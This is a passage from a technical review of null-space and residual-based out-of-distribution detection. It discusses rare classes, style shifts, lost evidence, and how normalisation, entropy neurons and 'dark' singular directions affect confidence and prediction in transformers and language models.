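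Another option is to keep using the residual's length but give some directions more weight. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, trained a small autoencoder to reconstruct the features of medical images. They divided the squared error in each direction by its usual variance, so that a small error in a normally stable direction counted for more. This raised the average AUROC over five tests from 81.6%, for an autoencoder scored by plain error length, to 86.0%. That was only one percentage point above the best length-based score, the ordinary PCA residual, which reached 85.0%.

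*Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) combines a residual in low-variance directions with that residual's alignment to the predicted class's weight vector. CORE's remainder has no such alignment because CORE removes the component along that vector.

### A residual that all classes share

It isn't clear how much of CORE's signal is specific to a class. Averaging and projection are both linear, so for correctly classified images the average remainder is the class mean without its component along w. The class mean includes whatever all classes have in common. In the earlier example of neural collapse, two classes had features (5, 1, 6) and (1, 5, 6), with weight vectors along (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The remainder for both is (3, 3, 6), the mean of all the training data.

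Real networks don't collapse completely, and Yang, Kim and Bahk argue that the variation left over differs between classes. The alignment gaps fit this explanation, but they would also be positive if OOD inputs pointed away from the overall mean. Replacing each class's stored direction with one shared direction would distinguish between the two explanations.

In *WDiscOOD* (2023), Chen, Lin and colleagues deliberately used the information that classes share. Their method first rescales the features so that variation within classes is equal in every direction. It then finds the directions that best separate the classes and measures an input's distance to the nearest class centre along them. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the centre of all the training data. The score is a weighted sum of the two distances.

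For ResNet-50, the method puts 1,000 directions in the separating subspace. The means of 1,000 classes can differ along at most 999 directions, so all classes have essentially the same centre outside this subspace. Chen and colleagues contrast their approach with residual-length scores, which are based on the assumption that familiar inputs have little left in the residual space. Chen and colleagues instead assume that this space contains plenty of information shared across classes. A familiar input can then have a long residual and still be close to the shared centre.

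The residual distance alone averaged 86.6% AUROC on ResNet-50 and 93.7% on ViT-B/16, compared with 84.0% and 92.4% for the PCA residual. Combining the residual distance with the distance to the nearest class raised its averages to 87.2% and 94.4%. Without the initial rescaling, the combined score fell to 81.2% on ResNet-50, so the advantage over the PCA residual may come as much from the rescaling as from the choice of subspace.

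The ResNet-50 in that experiment was also unusual, because energy had an average AUROC of 49.8% on it, no better than chance, but scored above 80% in most other tests on ImageNet ResNet-50s. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng et al., 2026) retested WDiscOOD on a ResNet-50 and found an average of 70.7%, against 80.5% for energy. WDiscOOD's AUROC on textures was almost the same as in 2023, at 91.6%, but on iNaturalist it was 66.0% instead of 95.6%. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on iNaturalist also fell, from 95.4% to 63.3%, which suggests that the two networks' features differ, not that the retest of WDiscOOD was faulty. Both methods rescale features by their variation within classes, which may make them especially sensitive to how a network was trained.

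## Rare classes, shifted images and evidence the features never held

A large null-space component is a sign of a new class only if images of known classes rarely have one. Most tests so far have used classifiers trained on similar numbers of images per class, and known-class images that looked like the training images. A null-space detector can raise false alarms when a known class is rare in the training data or appears in an unfamiliar style. It can also miss a new class if the network lost the evidence before computing the feature vector. Better scoring can reduce the false alarms, but no score that uses only the features can recover the lost evidence.

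### Scatter within rare classes

In a long-tailed dataset, some classes have many training images and others have only a few. Peng and colleagues examined classifiers trained on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and measured how widely the features of each class spread within the null space. For a class with n training images, feature vectors h₁, …, h_n and mean μ_c, their measure is

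scatter = (1 / (n − 1)) Σᵢ ‖P_null(hᵢ − μ_c)‖²

This is the usual sample variance, summed over all directions in the null space. It is zero if every image of the class has the same null-space component, however long that component is.

In the three-feature classifier, suppose three images of a common class have third features of 2.5, 3 and 3.5, while three images of a rare class have 1, 3 and 5. The sample variance is 0.25 for the common class and 4 for the rare one. A detector that rejects images whose null-space components are longer than 4 would accept all three common images but reject one of the rare ones.

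In general, the scatter and the class mean together determine the average squared length of the null-space component:

average of ‖P_null hᵢ‖² = ‖P_null μ_c‖² + ((n − 1) / n) × scatter

More scatter therefore means longer null-space components, unless the class mean lies closer to the origin in those directions. Peng and colleagues found that rare classes often had more scatter than common ones, but they didn't report the null-space components of the class means.

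Rare classes also had feature vectors 1.13 to 1.49 times longer in the networks that Peng and colleagues plotted. Making every feature vector in a class 1.49 times longer multiplies its scatter by 2.2, so length could account for much of the difference. Such scaling doesn't affect the NuSA score, but it lengthens the null-space component and can push an input past a threshold on that length.

Even a moderate difference in spread can cause many false alarms. Suppose null-space components follow a bell curve around zero, with a spread 1.5 times as wide for a rare class as for a common one. If the components vary in only one direction, a length threshold that rejects 5% of the common class rejects 19% of the rare class. If they vary equally in ten independent directions, a threshold set the same way rejects 62% of the rare class. A separate threshold for each class would be hard to set, since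 ten training images give little information about the most extreme 5% of a class.

These measurements cover only known classes. Images of new classes might have much longer null-space components than images of rare classes, in which case a higher threshold would separate the two. But if the lengths fall in the same range, any threshold that rejects images of new classes would also reject many rare-class images.

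### The cost of ignoring the null space

Peng and colleagues also compared energy with detectors that use the whole feature vector. Their own method, Hyperspherical Pooled Mahalanobis (HPM), makes two changes to the Mahalanobis distance. It scales every feature vector to length one, which removes the difference in length between rare and common classes. It also pools all classes to estimate how much features normally vary in each direction, because a class with n training images can show variation in at most n − 1 directions, far too few for a separate estimate if the class is rare.

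The table gives average AUROCs for a simple classifier, trained with cross-entropy and a correction for class frequency:

| Score | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 85.06% | 73.44% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.49% | 50.40% |
| Mahalanobis, pooled variation only | 45.39% | 54.81% |
| Mahalanobis, length one only | 77.65% | 71.95% |
| HPM (both changes) | 85.67% | 78.35% |

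The ordinary Mahalanobis distance uses every feature direction, including the null space, yet it did no better than chance. The energy score, which ignores the null space, did far better. Scaling the features to length one accounted for most of HPM's improvement, which fits the finding that rare classes have longer features. With both changes, HPM beat the energy score by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.9 on CIFAR-100.

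The effect of a proven blind spot can range from large to negligible, depending on the network. Energy beat HPM on four of the 11 networks that Peng and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and three of the 11 they tested on CIFAR-100. Those three CIFAR-100 networks had all trained on auxiliary outliers, which can make unfamiliar images easier to detect from the logits. The largest gap in HPM's favour was 17.1 points.

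HPM also uses the row-space component, so even the large gaps don't measure the value of the null space. Recomputing HPM from the row-space component alone would show how much the null space adds.

### Known classes in a new style

A known class can also produce unusual features when its appearance changes. In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that fail on images from a new domain, such as sketches instead of photographs. They identified one cause, "nullspace occupancy", in which the new images lie in the null space of the features the network learned from its training domain.

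They demonstrated this failure in networks trained on five datasets:

- RotatedMNIST, which contains handwritten digits turned by different angles
- PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object
- DomainNet, a larger collection of objects in several visual styles
- TerraIncognita, which contains wild animals photographed by automatic cameras in different places
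- ImageNet-R, which has paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes

Idnani and colleagues projected representations from intermediate layers onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy, which consistently improved performance on the new domains. Removing only the last layer's null-space component leaves every logit unchanged, so it could not have produced this improvement. The same is true of any earlier linear layer if its input affects the output only through that layer. The null space they removed must therefore also have included directions that affect the output but that the network didn't need to classify its training images. This makes their method closer to the principal-subspace residual, which also depends on the training data, than to NuSA.

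*Quantifying Overfitting* (Rezaei and Sabokrou, 2023) describes a second remedy, which uses orthogonal gradient descent to reduce null-space occupancy during training. This method restricts the direction of weight updates.

For the last layer, it matters whether a change of style adds a null-space component or also alters the row-space component. The table shows both cases for a drawing of an object from the first class:

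| Image | Feature vector | Logits | Prediction | Energy | NuSA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (4, 1, 0.5) | (4, 1) | correct | 4.05 | 0.99 |
| Drawing, null-space component added | (4, 1, 6) | (4, 1) | correct | 4.05 | 0.57 |
| Drawing, both components changed | (1, 1.2, 4) | (1, 1.2) | wrong | 1.80 | 0.36 |

Any loss of accuracy must involve the last layer's row space. In the bottom row, energy and NuSA both fall, and flagging the input is useful because the prediction is wrong. In the middle row, only NuSA falls, and a detector based on it would reject a correct answer.

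The middle row is realistic if null-space components contain information about style. In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied what these components contain by constructing images that a classifier treats as equivalent. Their method also removes the null-space component from a feature vector and maps the vectors with and without it into the embedding space of a vision-language model. The angle between the resulting embeddings shows how much meaning the component had. The demonstration page, *SING* (2026), lists colours, textures and backgrounds as examples of null-space content, and a known object can differ from its training photographs in all of these. This may help to explain why NuSA and the principal-subspace residual rated many texture photographs as unfamiliar even when they showed ImageNet objects.

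Whether such an alarm is a mistake depends on what the detector is for. Li and colleagues argue that in many applications the classifier should handle images that look mildly different, such as medical images from another hospital, instead of rejecting them. In those applications, a null-space detector could undo the benefit of a classifier that has learned to ignore style by rejecting such images.

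Logit-based detectors also raise false alarms on photographs that show several known classes, because a classifier has good reason to be uncertain about them. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs containing several labelled objects with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the usual thousand. Logit-based scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 60%. The null space could help here, since a photograph of two familiar objects might have an ordinary null-space component, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

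### Evidence lost before the last layer

A classifier can lose information when it turns an image into a feature vector, and again when its last layer turns that vector into logits. The null space contains only what the last layer discards. If photographs of a cat and a dog both produce the feature vector (4, 1, 0.5), no feature-based detector can tell them apart.

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier need not learn what sets a new class apart. To demonstrate this, they trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. The network classified 95% of test images correctly, but with pictures of dogs as OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of just 53.7%. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats.

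This doesn't prove that the features lacked the evidence. With 512 features and three classes, the last layer has a null space of at least 509 dimensions, and a plot with two axes can't show most of them. The Mahalanobis distance includes them, but in the long-tailed experiments it performed at chance on features from which HPM extracted useful evidence.

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test on two ResNets and two Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish ID from OOD feature vectors, then tested it on vectors it hadn't seen. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from OOD examples that a real detector wouldn't have. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder datasets from ImageNet. Li and colleagues treat the shortfall, 1 − AUROC, as an error that is irreducible for any feature-based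 method.

"Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss evidence that a nonlinear score would detect. Suppose the third feature is always 1 or 5 for ID inputs, depending on their class, and always 3 for OOD inputs. A linear score based on this feature has an AUROC of 50%, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates the two groups perfectly. The oracle's error is therefore only an estimate of how much evidence is missing.

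The estimate fell slowly as networks grew. Li and colleagues also tested ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained with DINOv2 on internet images, and its oracle error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%.

The oracle would have an error of 5% if one OOD image in ten had features indistinguishable from those of ImageNet images and it separated all the others perfectly. A detector that did equally well would have an FPR95 of about 9.5%. The maximum logit on the same network had an FPR95 of 44.8%, so in this simple case, most of the OOD images it missed would have features containing evidence that it didn't use. Better feature-based scores are therefore still possible, although the experiment doesn't show whether the unused evidence lies in the null space.

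### Choosing directions without seeing the outliers

A detector can miss evidence that the features contain. Li and colleagues tested this by computing principal components from ID and OOD features together and keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This selection raised AUROC by more than ten points on average, and on the Vision Transformers it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The gains are optimistic because the method used OOD images to choose the directions, but they show how much irrelevant directions can hurt detection.

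The best directions also differed between datasets. On a ViT-S/16, the 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but made detection of textures and iNaturalist's plants much worse. A null-space detector has the same problem because its directions are computed from W before it receives any outliers. Those directions may work for unusual textures but fail for unfamiliar animals.

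Combining features with logits didn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax probability on the same scale and added them. The sum did better than either score alone on textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The 2022 method that combines the residual with the logits was also inconsistent.

The objection that features lack the evidence is weaker for far-OOD images, because ActSub's success with the exact null space of a ResNet-50 shows that the network had encoded much of what made such images unusual. Missing evidence may partly explain why the near-OOD results are weaker.

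### How labels and pretraining affect the evidence

The training labels affect which differences a network learns to encode. *Semantic or Covariate* describes a classifier, trained with all dog breeds merged into one class, that has difficulty recognising a new breed as new. Labelling each breed separately would encourage the classifier to learn the differences between breeds. Two networks with the same architecture but different training labels could therefore differ in whether they detect a new breed in the same photograph.

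*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) describes how classifiers trained on a single domain, such as one type of medical scan, can also lose the information that identifies that domain. The problem extends to inputs from similar domains, which are more likely to reach a deployed system by accident. In one such case, pretrained features reduced FPR95 to 0.4%.

This is strong evidence that the missing information can be recovered from pretrained features, but not that it was hidden in the original classifier's null space. The remedy is weaker when the training images are very varied, because a few outliers among them can push the acceptance threshold so high that the filter lets through many images from other domains.

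Pretraining can also make a test easier than it looks. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may already have learned about the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for such networks, while their accuracy on ImageNet barely changed. Still, they found that pretraining on many classes generally helps. *GradPCA* reports that using pretrained features crucially affects which detectors succeed, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned feature space largely determines how well detection works.

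Earlier layers of the same network may also provide evidence. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that they are often far more useful than the final feature vector for classifying images after a distribution shift. This suggests that some information disappears shortly before the last layer, although the result concerns accuracy rather than the detection of new classes.

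Linear probes could show where the evidence is lost. If a probe can separate ID from OOD images using an earlier layer but not using h, the usable evidence probably disappears between the two. If a probe succeeds with the null-space component of h but not with the row-space component, the last layer discards the evidence. Li and colleagues trained their oracle on the whole feature vector, so its results don't show which component held the evidence.

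## Transformers with small features or a normalisation step

The null-space theorem assumes that the last layer ignores some directions and that the feature vector goes straight into that layer. Many transformers break one or both assumptions. A layer with at least as many outputs as features normally ignores no direction completely. If the network rescales the features just before the last layer, a component perpendicular to every class vector can lower the model's confidence. Language models usually break both assumptions. Most research on their weakest directions concerns confidence and the use of context, not unfamiliar inputs.

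### More outputs than features

Language models, like ViT-B/16, have more outputs than features. GPT-2 Small, an early one, has 768 features for the 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary. One can still define an approximate null space, as ActSub does, by sorting the directions from the largest singular value to the smallest and keeping those after the first k:

approximate null space = span of vₖ₊₁, …, v_d

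The cut-off k is a choice. The language-model studies below count between about 1% and 5% of directions as weak.

In the 2022 tests by Wang and colleagues, the principal-subspace residual easily beat energy on textures with BiT, but not with ViT-B/16, where it scored 92.21% against 93.39%. The missing null space could explain this, but so could ViT-B/16's extra pretraining. Two other transformers from the same paper help to separate these explanations. The table gives average AUROCs over four OOD datasets:

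| Network | Features | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Residual | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 2,048 | no | 84.14% | 78.48% |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | yes | 92.93% | 94.90% |
| DeiT | 768 | no | 84.15% | 72.80% |
| Swin | 1,024 | yes | 92.88% | 87.77% |

DeiT normally has no null space either, yet the residual beat energy by 11 points, although its FPR95 was slightly worse. The residual also led on Swin, which had the same pretraining data as ViT-B/16. So neither the lack of a null space nor the pretraining data is enough of an explanation by itself. Energy can also lose evidence that the thousand logits contain, as *CORE* showed on ViT-B/16.

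### Dividing by the length of the features

Many language models apply root-mean-square normalisation just before the last layer:

rms(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

logits = W(h / rms(h)) + b

With this step added, the three-feature classifier gives the following results:

| Feature vector | Divisor | Normalised vector | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0.5) | 2.40 | (1.67, 0.42, 0.21) | 0.78 | 1.92 |
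| (4, 1, 6) | 4.20 | (0.95, 0.24, 1.43) | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| (4, 1, −6) | 4.20 | (0.95, 0.24, −1.43) | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| (8, 2, 12) | 8.41 | (0.95, 0.24, 1.43) | 0.67 | 1.35 |

The third feature is still perpendicular to both class vectors, but a large value increases the divisor and so shrinks the other two features. The first two vectors had identical logits without normalisation, but their energies now differ. The last row shows the drawback that doubling a feature vector, which used to raise its energy from 4.05 to 8.00, now has no effect.

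Adding a null-space vector to the normalised vector that enters W leaves every logit unchanged, but adding it before normalisation generally does not. In most networks, the last step of normalisation, after dividing, is to multiply each feature by a learned weight. Suppose these weights are (2, 1) and W is the single row (1, −1). The direction that leaves the logit unchanged is (1, 1) after the multiplication, but (1, 2) before it. To avoid confusing the two, researchers often multiply the learned weights into W and use the vector from just before the weights are applied.

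That vector, û, always has the same length, √d. If the last layer has an exact null space, the logits therefore reveal how long the null-space component is:

‖P_null û‖² = d − ‖W⁺(logits − b)‖²

Here W includes the learned weights, and b includes any learned shift. The logits determine everything about the component except its direction, so a suitable function of the logits could compute the NuSA score of û, although energy isn't that function.

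LayerNorm, the kind of normalisation used in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of the features from each feature. This removes any component along (1, 1, …, 1) before the vector reaches the last layer.

### Neurons that change confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that language models use this route to adjust their confidence. They studied "entropy neurons" in the final block. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so higher entropy means lower confidence. Each neuron in the block adds a fixed vector to the features, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Entropy neurons add unusually long vectors that have little direct effect on the logits.

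In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of the output matrix drop sharply to near zero around the 755th of 768. The entropy neurons' vectors lie almost entirely in the directions with these near-zero values. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, may encourage such a drop. Of two otherwise identical Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the one trained with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so.

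To test how the neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss, the negative log probability of the actual next token. They then repeated the test with the normalisation's divisor frozen at its original value. The first change is the total effect and the second is the direct effect, so they measured the part that depends on normalisation as

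1 − direct effect / total effect

In the three-feature classifier, changing (4, 1, 6) to (4, 1, 0.5) raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.78. If the divisor is held at 4.20, the top probability stays at 0.67, so the increase comes entirely from normalisation.

Six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small showed a large gap between the two effects, while 100 random neurons showed no significant gap. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect must have come through the logits directly.

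The strongest of the six neurons slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong. Similarly, raising the third feature in the example from 0.5 to 6 increases the loss by 0.15 if the first class is correct but reduces it by 0.39 if the second is.

This neuron is especially active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average over the first copy. This lowered entropy by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on natural text with repeated six-token phrases. When they disabled an attention head that detects repetition, the neuron's average activation during the repeat fell from about 9 to 4.

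Repeated text is highly predictable, yet it strengthens a component in the directions with the least effect on the logits. An OOD detector that treats a large component in those directions as a sign of unfamiliarity could therefore flag a passage because it is repetitive.

### Later tests of the mechanism

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test by removing normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced each varying divisor with a constant, fine-tuning the models as they went. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the input-dependent activity of the top three entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss. The fine-tuning may explain part of this, since it also weakened the neurons in a control model that kept its normalisation.

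The model without normalisation was more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the model with it, and its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues think the neurons explain only part of this change.

Baroni and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL with and without normalisation on the Pile, a varied text collection. The model without normalisation had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a few sequences caused almost all of the difference. After the researchers removed sequences with tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, the averages were 2.40 and 2.37. Normalisation may therefore protect a model from extreme confidence on strange inputs, but the experiment did not measure how much of those inputs' features lay in the weak directions.

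Another follow-up, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), reports that entropy neurons are largely the same before and after post-training, so they can't account for how post-training changes a model's confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), also a follow-up, reports that disabling these neurons also affects whether a model answers from its prompt or from stored knowledge, more than disabling random neurons does.

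### What the weak directions contain

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) examined the weakest 5% of output directions in three LLaMA2 models and called them the "dark" subspace. He concluded that the main use of these directions is to create attention sinks. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention, even when no token is relevant. It can put the excess on the first token, whose vector lies almost entirely in the dark subspace through most of the network. Cancedda had expected the subspace to hold long-range information about the text, where it wouldn't disturb the next prediction.

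Cancedda tested this in LLaMA2 13B by swapping components between texts. The first token is the same in every text, so the swap left it intact. The loss did not rise sharply when the swap included the dark directions, but it did when he filtered those directions out of the first token alone. When he kept the dark directions and removed another 25% after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

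Other tokens that attract attention from much of the later text also have unusually large dark components. A token can therefore have a large component because of its role in the network, even when the text is familiar. The first token's sink vector disappears in the last few layers, so it is mainly a problem for detectors that use earlier layers.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, found a second use for the dark directions. They left the first token alone and shuffled the dark components of the other tokens within each text, in layers 20 to 23. As a control, they shuffled components from the middle of the singular-value range, matched for damage to ordinary text prediction. The table gives the share of cases in which the model rated the target answer as more likely than the alternative:

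| Model and task | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, altered fact in a passage | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, stored facts about cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, altered fact in a passage | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stored facts about cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the dark components made the models less likely to follow the passage but barely affected their stored knowledge. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Cancedda's result, because a particular ability can disappear with little change in average loss on ordinary text.

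Kuleshova and colleagues then used the dark share of a token's vector, ‖P_dark h‖ / ‖h‖, to help detect answers that a source text doesn't support. This is the null-space share with an approximate null space, but the usual interpretation is reversed, so a low share counts as a warning and a high share suggests that the model is using the source. Their detector, DarkLens, combines this share with a measure of reliance on stored knowledge. On a summarisation test, it had the highest AUROC for five of six models. DarkLens can use a middle layer, but later layers can still act on the dark directions there, so the model doesn't really ignore them.

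### Small changes that decide the next token

In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) showed that these "dark" directions matter for the prediction in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, despite their name. For each text, Xu replaced the final vector's component in the weakest 5% of directions with an average from other texts. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the probabilities and the loss several times as much.

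The reason is that a singular value counts all tokens equally, while the prediction depends mostly on a few plausible ones. If Δₜ is the change in the logit of token t, V is the number of tokens and pₜ is the token's probability, then

squared logit change = (1/V) Σ (Δₜ − Δₛ)²

prediction change ≈ ½ Σ pₜpₛ(Δₜ − Δₛ)²

Both sums run over all pairs of tokens t and s, and adding the same constant to every logit does not change the first. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a squared logit change of 2ε² and a prediction change of about ε²/2. Changing the logits of two very unlikely tokens in the same way gives the same squared logit change but has almost no effect on the prediction. Xu found that the weakest directions contain a large share of the difference between the leading candidates.

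The size of the effect varied between texts. The weak directions changed the prediction more than random directions did in only 47–68% of documents, depending on the model. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

Xu held the normalisation's divisor fixed in the main test, so this effect is separate from the one Stolfo and colleagues described. The effect persisted when the divisor could vary. A logit-based detector may still respond to changes in an approximate null space, because a small change there can turn a confident prediction into a tie, which lowers the maximum softmax probability.

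### Wrong answers and unfamiliar text

The weak directions can help identify wrong answers. In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to do this from about 5% of the directions. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it reached an AUROC of 84.0% on NQ Open, a set of factual questions. The same method reached 67.6% with randomly chosen singular directions.

This study comes closer than the others to testing unfamiliarity. The test data included every question that the model had failed to answer correctly in ten attempts, but the training data included none of these. A detector that recognised questions beyond the model's knowledge would therefore also have scored well. But the study's detector learned from answers labelled right or wrong, and a model can answer an ordinary question incorrectly.

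No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether unfamiliar text has a larger share of its features in an output matrix's weak directions. *AP-OOD* (2026) detects unfamiliar text, such as a cooking recipe given to a model trained to summarise news, but does so by pooling information from individual tokens. According to its introduction, many existing detectors assume a classifier, which language models usually lack.

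A direct test would measure how much of the normalised vector entering the last layer lies in the null space, and compare this share between familiar and unfamiliar texts. The two sets would need similar amounts of repetition, since repeated text activates entropy neurons, and similar reliance on a source passage, since that may also raise the share. The test would also have to check whether the share detects unfamiliar texts better than entropy or energy does, because normalisation may already have turned a large null-space component into lower confidence.
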